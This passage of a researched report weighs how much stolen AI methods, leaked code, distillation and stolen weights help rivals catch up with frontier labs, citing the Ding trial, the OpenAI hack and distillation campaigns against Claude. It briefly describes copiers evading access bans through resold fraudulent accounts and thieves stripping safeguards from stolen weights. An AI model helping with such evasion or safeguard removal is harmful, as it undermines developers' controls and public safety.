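DeepSeek had also tried process rewards and a tree search, much like the techniques Lambert had guessed at, and couldn't get either to work well. This suggests that the clues from 2023 were a poor guide to what would work for DeepSeek, though OpenAI may still have used such techniques. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it already had an important part of the method and may have needed OpenAI's release mainly as a reason to commit to it.

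How long the secret lasted depends on where the clock starts and stops.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First reports of Q* | o1-preview | 10 months |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek's preview | 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| o1-preview | The May 2025 version of R1, the first open-weight model to close the gap in tests by Cloutier and colleagues | 8.5 months |
| First reports of Q* | DeepSeek-R1 | 14 months |

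For 14 months, the formula gives a 3.6-fold edge. This secret was probably worth more on several science and mathematics tests, where Epoch AI put the gain at about tenfold, so the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range was about right for those tests for a while. But the method was presumably worth less in November 2023, when it was solving school problems, and by January 2025 anyone could read how to do something similar.

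### Chinchilla, and what insiders know

Several labs can hold the same secret at once. DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, on how to balance model size and data, in March 2022. People at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it, according to Buck and Anders' *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They may have found it independently, or staff who left OpenAI to found Anthropic may have taken some of the knowledge with them. Either way, the result didn't give any of the three companies much of an edge over the other two, however long everyone else went without it. Because DeepMind published it, nobody knows how long the rest of the field would have taken to find it.

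According to the essay, Buck Shlegeris also thinks OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. Knowing about a disappointing result like that could save a rival a lot of compute, and the result is hard to infer from a product.

Shlegeris estimates the value of everything insiders know. He asks how many months early he would need to see what he will learn from public sources and rumours for it to be as useful as the private information he would get by working at a frontier AI company. His answer is 2.5 months, close to the median answer of the AI company staff he has asked. With g = 3, a lead of 2.5 months is an edge of about 1.26.

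A thief would probably gain more than this. Shlegeris was judging information by its use for AI safety, and he considers algorithms the least important kind for that purpose. A rival building a model would want many details that he could ignore. He is also unusually well connected and already hears a lot of gossip from inside the companies. Because companies compartmentalize information, he thinks a technical employee knows enough to close more than half, but not all, of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

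He expects the insiders' advantage to shrink while competition forces companies to release models quickly, but thinks it could grow a lot if one company pulls ahead by using AI to do its research. In that case g, the factor by which methods improve each year, would probably rise too. If methods improved 30-fold a year, secrets would have to last only about eight months to give a 10-fold edge, so Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true.

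Any history of secrets is also biased, because people can only measure how long a secret lasted if it came out. Others seem to last much longer. Shlegeris notes that very little is public about how frontier companies train their models' characters, and that even developers who publish their weights keep things like data mixtures private.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers have much more data on how long rivals take to match a model's abilities. Most compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with the best closed ones. They measure the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score.

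Cloutier and colleagues argue that followers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. For each era, they averaged scores on a few tests that mattered at the time and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model. This took about 17 months for early scaling, counting from the release of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, and 8.5 months for reasoning. For agents, it took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They describe this as a halving with each era, but the last drop was less than half, and the pattern rests on only three eras.

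Epoch AI's figures moved slightly the other way. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 study. The two groups' estimates for 2026 are fairly close. They disagree more about earlier periods, where estimates depend heavily on what counts as catching up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the original R1 as matching o1-preview after 130 days, or 4.3 months. If that is right, catch-up times didn't fall between reasoning and agents.

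The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models on software, science, mathematics and cyberattacks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, cover only hacking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, measures Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes.

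| Measured by | Model and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
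| scaling01, July | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3, cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis' progress index | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

If these lags were the lifetimes of secrets, a threefold yearly rate would imply private edges of 1.1 to 2.1 times. That is far below 10, and the lags show no steady trend towards two years and no clear trend towards zero. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through the lags on Artificial Analysis' main index, which reached zero on 3 December. But his average over 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. When that date came, Raschka put the best open-weight model three months behind. On cyberattacks, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the lag has broadly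 held since July, after falling from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

Estimates based on past lags also count only gaps that have closed. Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and Kimi K3 was still far below it on Epoch AI's index in July. By extending trends, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would need 9 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, about twice the lag found by looking back. Particular abilities can spread sooner. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks on its own. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do this.

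### Why the lag is not the life of a secret

Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, shows how much other factors can affect a lag. It came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index to GPT-5's 150, well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. If methods improve threefold a year, they would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7 between the two releases. Something else must explain the remaining factor of nearly 7, unless the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative, is badly wrong.

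Distillation can pass on some of a model's abilities without the methods behind them, so Shlegeris thinks the capability gap understates how far behind open-weight developers are on algorithms. According to scaling01, Chinese models' scores on Artificial Analysis' index have risen faster than American models' since some time between August and October 2025, despite America's advantage in compute. Distillation might explain this, but so might the fact that following an approach is easier than discovering it.

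But a shortage of compute can keep a rival far behind even after a secret has become worthless because the rival knows it. In the two-lab example, Lab B had a tenth of Lab A's compute and was still about ten months behind after it stole every method. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

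Public benchmarks tend to make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can train on tasks very similar to the ones in public tests, and sometimes on the test questions themselves. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public software test, not far below the 81% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test that CAISI built, which asks a model to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private test may also be harder, which would leave more room for differences. But the wider gap fits with a change at Artificial Analysis in October, when the gap between open and closed models quadrupled after the firm moved most of its index to private questions or answers.

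Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 tests, none of them on cyberattacks, and its Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on cyberattacks, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

Finally, lags are measured from release to release, and companies don't release models as soon as they finish them. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Axios reported in November 2026 that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. If a leader holds a finished model for four months and a follower holds its own for one month, a four-month lag between releases means a seven-month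 lag between finished models. The methods behind an unreleased model are also harder to infer, since outsiders can't use it.

Nobody can calculate how far these errors offset each other, but the lags can still be used to check extreme claims. If American labs had a private 100-fold advantage from methods alone, on top of their extra chips, open-weight models could have come within a few months of them only if distillation and test-focused training had made up nearly all of that advantage.

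### Discovery, inference or leak

A rival can discover a method independently, infer it from a product, or learn it through a leak, whether from a spy, a careless conversation or someone who changes jobs. Better security does nothing to prevent independent discovery and little to prevent inference, which a lab can slow only by hiding or delaying its products.

A lab that discovers a method independently has usually done earlier work leading up to it, such as DeepSeek's algorithm paper from February 2024. Failed attempts are also good evidence of independent discovery, because a lab that had the full answer would have less reason to use compute on approaches that don't work. If several labs have the same method before anyone has released or published it, as with Chinchilla, they can't have inferred it from a product, but some may still have learned it through a leak.

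If rivals mostly infer methods from products, they should copy visible methods faster than hidden ones. Users could see that o1 thought for a long time before answering, for example, but they can't see how a company filters its data. If rivals took, say, four months to match visible methods and two years to match hidden ones, they would be relying mostly on inference, and hidden methods would be much more valuable to steal. If both took equally long, that would suggest independent discovery or leaks. The comparison is hard to make because outsiders often don't know that a hidden method exists until someone reveals it.

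A rival's work most strongly suggests a leak when it includes details that the rival couldn't see and had no reason to choose, such as the same arbitrary settings or harmless mistake. A lab could plant such a detail in its internal documents and look for it elsewhere, but that would work only if the rival published its code or recipe. Access logs and court records would be better evidence. A lab's impression of what rivals know isn't reliable. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about its reasoning method.

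The timing of DeepSeek-R1 suggests a combination of discovery and inference. DeepSeek released no model comparable to o1-preview during the ten months when rumours about Q* circulated, then released one ten weeks after o1-preview came out. If the full method had leaked to DeepSeek in 2023, it would probably have released one sooner. A smaller leak, of a few settings or of the news that the approach worked, could have happened at any point without changing those dates.

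## What has been taken from AI companies so far

The few court records and company statements that exist are more direct evidence of theft than release dates. When rivals release similar models a few months apart, the timing alone rarely shows whether anyone stole anything. Leaving aside distillation campaigns, the best-known public cases are one criminal conviction, two intrusions, an accidental release, some lawsuits and a recent arrest.

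### The engineer who copied 14,000 pages from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped the graphics chips in its data centres run AI efficiently. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023 he copied 1,255 internal documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account, according to the government's figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors picked out 105 of these as trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets into seven categories covering three kinds of hardware. The table's last column is inferred from the indictment's descriptions.

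| Hardware | What the documents described | What a thief would need to use them fully |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own AI chips, called TPUs (three categories) | The inner workings of the chips, the design of TPU machines and systems, and the software that manages them | TPUs, or a factory able to make something similar |
| Graphics chips that Google buys (two categories) | Google's custom machines for these chips, and the software that makes many of them work together | A large number of similar chips |
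| Google's network card, the SmartNIC (two categories) | A special chip for moving data quickly, and the card's networking software | The card, or a factory able to make its chip |

The categories describe how Google gets thousands of chips to work as one computer, so Ding took mostly engineering know-how that Google had written down. Little of it was the kind of algorithmic secret Aschenbrenner had in mind, and the categories don't include model weights, training data or a new way to train a model.

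By the defence's account, the documents weren't closely held either. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of them and that some of the information was already in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors had alleged that Google limited access to people whose jobs required it. The jury convicted Ding on every theft count, so it must have accepted that at least some of the documents were trade secrets.

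### What he managed to build

The Wire China, which followed the trial, reports that a recruiter introduced Ding to six Chinese companies, with little success. One thought he had too little experience with graphics chips. Another worried that Google's systems were so self-contained that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. That worry is a small piece of evidence for the know-how view, because it suggests that even someone who had worked on Google's systems might be less useful outside the company.

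In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing, and made his first uploads. In June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. By February 2023 the two men were planning to buy many Nvidia A100 or H100 chips and build a supercomputer to train a language model. The United States had already restricted sales of both chips to China.

They wanted to raise $5 million to $8 million, and that April they met three well-known investment firms, none of which invested. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, saw a market for the product but wanted more detail on the implementation before judging whether the plan would work. By then Ding had copied hundreds of documents on roughly that subject. Either he kept their contents out of the pitch or he couldn't turn them into a convincing plan. Prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded more documents when investors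 asked for technical details, but they offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anyone or opened his copies after uploading them.

Ding then left Rongshu and started his own company, Zhisuan, with two full-time employees and one part-time. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds start-ups, took a 7% stake, for which it normally paid $300,000. At its investor day in November 2023, Ding said in his slides that fewer than ten people in the world could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips, and that he was one of them. He planned to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and then adapt it to Chinese conditions.

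Ding had a cooperation agreement with a university and a list of prospective customers that included state-owned companies, but apparently no product. Prosecutors said even the demonstration video he sent to MiraclePlus showed him explaining Google's technology. According to the defence memo summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided over the trial, found that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his start-up going.

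Ding also ran out of time. In December 2023 he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, and late that month someone outside Google told the company about his pitch. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and FBI agents searched his home the day before the flight.

Nobody knows what a well-funded team could have done with the files in two or three years, and the expert witnesses disagreed about it. According to prosecutors, their experts said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to build. The defence's expert, Steve Novak, found it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Both sides could be partly right, because good design documents might save a large company with its own chip designers years of work and still be nearly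 useless to a company of four people.

### What the courts found

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* presented the case as theft for the benefit of China. In August Judge Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his thefts would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge wrote that the evidence merely suggested a later intent "to make money off the Chinese government," according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He called the theft itself "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's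 *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient (Rosen, 2026, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*). Ding's lawyers had asked for a sentence in that range, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors couldn't show he intended one. But Google still had its designs after the theft, so a small loss doesn't show that the files were worth little to a competitor. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over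 US AI trade-secret theft*).

In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities, accusing them of taking part in or supporting significant theft of trade secrets (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists all five). This was a government decision, not a court finding. The accusation against MiraclePlus is also in some tension with what prosecutors alleged at trial, which was that Ding had deceived MiraclePlus by setting up a false email account to pose as a Google vice-president and act as his own reference.

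Ding had thousands of pages of engineering documents and still built nothing, but this is weak evidence about what a capable rival could do with the same files, mainly because he seems never to have used them. He also had very little money, three employees and no large stock of chips, so his failure fits both the know-how view and the compute view.

### Stolen conversations at OpenAI

The intrusion into OpenAI in early 2023 is closer to what Aschenbrenner feared. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems and taken details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

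OpenAI told its staff about the hack in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, but this has not been established. Aschenbrenner warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets.

A discussion forum is a likely place to find the one-sentence secrets that Toner describes, along with remarks about failed experiments. This forum was especially interesting because of the timing: OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and had finished training it months earlier. But nobody has shown that the hacker passed the material on or that a rival used it. A private individual without many chips couldn't have done much with it alone.

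A more recent case at OpenAI also concerns conversations. TechSpot reported that authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, which is only mildly reassuring, because someone recording executives would presumably be after plans and ideas. The accusation alone doesn't establish that the device recorded anything valuable or that a competitor was going to receive it.

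### The code Anthropic published by accident

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging a release. The code was for the software that lets the model read files, run commands and keep track of a long task, and it revealed some unannounced features. It did not include the weights of the Claude models, so nobody could use it to run Claude without paying Anthropic for access.

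Programmers copied the code to public sites within hours, and some began rewriting it in other programming languages. Anthropic sent copyright notices to get copies taken down, but by then any competitor could have read the code. No major rival is known to have built a product from it, though one that borrowed a few design ideas would have had little reason to admit it.

Because everyone got Anthropic's code at once, the leak is a rough test of how much half a million lines of it were worth. If the code had been a large part of Anthropic's advantage, other companies' agents should have improved sharply in the following months, but the lags measured that spring and summer show no obvious large drop. The test isn't very strong. OpenAI and Google had already published the source code of similar tools, so rivals had less to learn than the number of lines suggests. It is also hard to separate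 the benefits of a better tool from those of a better model.

### The breach at a supplier

Mercor hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade examples for training AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In April 2026, after Mercor confirmed a breach, Wired reported that Meta had paused its work with the company. Hackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data. AI companies worried that the breach might have exposed details of how they train their models, as well as personal information about contractors.

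Instructions to graders and collections of training tasks can reveal which abilities a lab is paying to improve and how it defines a good answer. A thief with fewer chips than the lab could still use some of this, since Patel and Han found that better data helps even in small training runs. A breach at a shared supplier can expose several labs at once, even if each has good security of its own. But there is no public evidence that anyone has trained a competitive model on Mercor's data.

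### Lawsuits between the labs

American AI companies have also accused each other. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he copied confidential files about its Grok models. A federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but her order didn't settle whether he stole anything or whether the files were valuable.

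xAI sued OpenAI itself the next month. It alleged that OpenAI was hiring away its staff to get its secrets, including source code and knowledge of how xAI builds data centres so quickly. The second of these is interesting because it is closer to organisational skill than to an algorithm, yet xAI believed that one departing executive could take a valuable part of it to a competitor.

Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged its new employees to steal, or that they used any stolen secrets after joining. The ruling only addressed what xAI alleged, so it doesn't show that the employees took nothing. It does illustrate that use is hard to prove, because a company can often tell from its own logs that someone copied a file, but the evidence of what happened to it afterwards is in a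 competitor's records or an engineer's memory.

Scale AI, which supplies training data, brought a similar suit against Mercor in September 2025. It accused a former employee of taking more than 100 confidential documents, many of them about customers. Such documents could help a competitor win contracts without helping it train a better model, so counting trade-secret suits would overstate how often technical secrets are at issue.

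### How much the silence proves

No public case shows a stolen secret producing a frontier model. How much this should lower someone's estimate that it has happened depends on how likely such a theft would be to become public. Suppose they start with an estimate of 50%. The lack of a public case should lower it to about 17% if a successful theft would have had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, but only to about 44% if that chance were 20%.

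The known cases suggest that the chance of a theft becoming publicly known is fairly low, at least for espionage by a state. Ding copied files from Google for about a year. In December, a Google investigator questioned him about a smaller set of uploads, accepted his signed statement that he had deleted everything, and closed the case. Google found out about the year of copying later that month, only after he had advertised his start-up plans on stage in Beijing and somebody reported him. A more careful spy with no start-up to promote might never have come to Google's attention. OpenAI did detect its intruder, but the public didn't hear about it for more than a year.

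Thieves who get caught are also probably less skilled than those who get away. A state intelligence service could pass stolen documents to a company that already had chips and experienced engineers, neither of which Ding had. His lack of results therefore tells us little about what the most successful thieves have gained.

The lack of reported cases is somewhat better evidence about theft between American companies. The former colleagues of a researcher who left may notice that a competitor has suddenly adopted their method, and a lawsuit that gets far enough can force the competitor to hand over internal records. But a researcher who remembers a useful idea and mentions it in a new job leaves almost no trace.

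A very good model is also much harder to hide than a theft. If stolen methods had let a company with few chips overtake the leaders, people would have noticed the model even if they never learned how the company built it. No such model has appeared, which is decent evidence that theft alone has not yet erased the American lead. But theft could be part of the reason that Chinese developers are four months behind instead of eight, and the public cases would look the same either way.

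## Copying or stealing the finished model

A rival can benefit from a lab's secrets and skill without learning either, because the finished model contains their results. The rival can train its own model on the finished model's outputs, which is called distillation, or steal the weights.

### How distillation works

The copier starts with a base model that it has pretrained itself or downloaded. Distillation then goes roughly like this:

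1. The copier gets access to a stronger model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so copiers there go through resellers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one network of resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copiers' requests with unrelated ones.
2. The copier writes prompts aimed at a particular ability, such as data analysis, and sends tens of thousands of variations.
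3. It collects the replies and checks their quality, partly in case the provider has tampered with them.
4. It trains its own model on the replies, adjusting the weights to make the model more likely to write what the stronger model wrote.
5. It continues with reinforcement learning.

Copiers collect more than finished answers. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. The result may not match how Claude reached the answer, but it can still teach another model to reason. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, and those grades can serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. Other prompts were meant to generate new training tasks.

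Epoch AI cites Lambert's point that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale trial and error, so a developer copying a model probably still has to build training environments and run the reinforcement learning itself. It also needs either someone else's base model or enough chips to pretrain a good one.

A copier gets some of the benefit of a private method without learning the method. Suppose Anthropic has a better way of choosing programming problems for training, and Claude writes better code as a result. A model trained on Claude's code will pick up part of that improvement, but the copier can't apply the method to its next model and has to copy again. MiniMax did something like this when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, moving nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

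### The campaigns that Anthropic and the US government describe

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
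| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use by agents |

The campaigns probably differed a lot in value. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. It notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into another model. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, DeepSeek got only about 1.2 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic's figures are much stronger evidence of large-scale copying by MiniMax than by DeepSeek, though DeepSeek could have copied other companies' models too.

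A later campaign was larger than these three combined. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of extracting Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued an advisory making similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (listed as Z.ai). The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not say the government directed them.

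The advisory linked DeepSeek's copying to its R1 and V3 models. The American models DeepSeek copied included Grok 4, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. xAI released Grok 4 about six months after the original R1, so at least some of the copying must have been for later versions.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies also use, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry had taken much the same position in July on claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3. In its introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers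 Reporter's Question*, CSET points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers saw no evidence for the claims about Kimi K3, and that others pointed to the model's own technical innovations. The September advisory came later and was more specific. Anthropic also says that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records, and it has an interest in the matter as a competitor and a supporter of export controls. Still, several American companies and three agencies have now made similar accusations, so large-scale copying probably took place. It is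 less clear how much the copiers gained.

### How much of the gap distillation can close

Outsiders can study this because DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME (a hard maths competition), MATH (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The sizes are the number of parameters each model uses per token.

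| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model still does well on MATH, but not on the other two tests. GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Corrected for guessing, R1 scores 62% and the smallest model about 12%. Small models may be unable to store the scientific knowledge that GPQA requires, while many MATH problems need only a limited set of techniques. Even the 32-billion-parameter model, which is nearly as large as R1 by this measure, scores nine points lower than R1 on GPQA. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so it can store much more.

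Because of this difference, how much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and a hundred or more on MATH. A company that wants one narrow skill can therefore get it with far less compute.

Evidence on broader ability is patchier. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of the process, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction there. OpenAI's mini models learn from its larger ones, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on questions that require recalling facts. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but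 probably not tenfold.

If distillation were worth a factor of four to Lab B, it would save the lab about six months in the earlier two-lab example, slightly more than stealing all of Lab A's methods and using them perfectly would. But distillation mostly makes a model more like its teacher, so it's much better for catching up than for getting ahead. Lab B would also have to repeat it for each new model.

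Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even primary reason that Chinese companies keep up, and that public information didn't show how much it contributed. The agencies' word "core" implies a larger role. They may have intelligence that she didn't, but the advisory's summary supports the claim mostly by describing how much the companies copied, and a company could copy billions of tokens and learn little from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI industry.

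On the public evidence, Toner's view looks more likely. A severalfold saving is large, but a copier needs a good base model and the engineers to train it further to get it. The next year or so should provide a better test. The Information reported in November that American companies and the government were restricting Chinese access to American models. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese models should fall further behind once those restrictions start to work, although tighter chip controls could have the same effect.

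The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it obtained through distillation. That data probably cost little. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $60,000, and MiniMax's 100 billion would cost $1.5 million. The larger omissions are DeepSeek's own earlier experiments, which it said it had excluded, and whatever American companies spent making the models it copied.

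### What a thief could do with the weights

Stolen weights would give a thief the whole model instead of an imitation. The thief could train it further, remove its safeguards and run it without an account that could be banned. It would also be more useful for training another model, because a customer usually sees only the text a model produces, while someone with the weights can see the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Training another model to match those probabilities is closer to the original form of distillation, which Google researchers published in 2015.

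Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some algorithmic insights more strategically valuable than any single model, because a company can use them in many models. A thief without the compute or staff to use an insight could sell it to someone who has both. Many more thieves could use stolen weights, since running a model takes far less compute and skill than training one.

Weights alone would not let the thief make the next model from scratch. Some of the design is easy to recover, because the sizes of the arrays in the file show roughly how many layers the network has and how wide they are. But the file doesn't include the training data, the training code or any record of which designs failed. The thief could keep improving the stolen model for a while, but would need its own chips and a good training recipe to match a successor that the victim had pretrained with several times the compute.

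Running the model for many users also takes a lot of hardware. The weights alone of a hypothetical 2-terabyte model would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips, so a thief might need 32 to run a single copy. If the model uses 200 billion parameters per token, with two operations per parameter, each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A chip that manages 10¹⁴ FLOP per second while generating text, about a tenth of its top speed, produces 250 tokens a second. The 32 chips could then run about 80 agents, each generating 100 tokens a second. Running 10,000 such agents would take 4,000 chips.

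A small criminal group could use a stolen model for its own purposes but couldn't run a rival to ChatGPT. A company like Moonshot already serves its own models to the public, so it would have most of the software and skill needed to serve a stolen one. It might still need to adapt the model to its chips, and the more chips it used for customers, the fewer it would have for research.

### When a model can do AI research

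Fault diagnosis and research judgment were among the kinds of know-how least likely to be in a stolen file, but that is changing as models learn to do AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help.

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
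| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Watching training runs for problems | 79% from August to mid-October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% from August to mid-October |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models might not explain all of the improvement. The figures are also averages for only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, which are probably easier for agents than the rest of the job.

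Even so, the 79% matters to the know-how argument. Hugging Face's team saved its training run by noticing that something was wrong while the loss still looked normal. If a model can do some of that work, a thief who copies the weights also gets skill that once only departing staff could take from a lab. The theft could also be worth more than hiring away an engineer, because the thief could run many copies of the model at once. Aschenbrenner expected weights to become more valuable for this reason.

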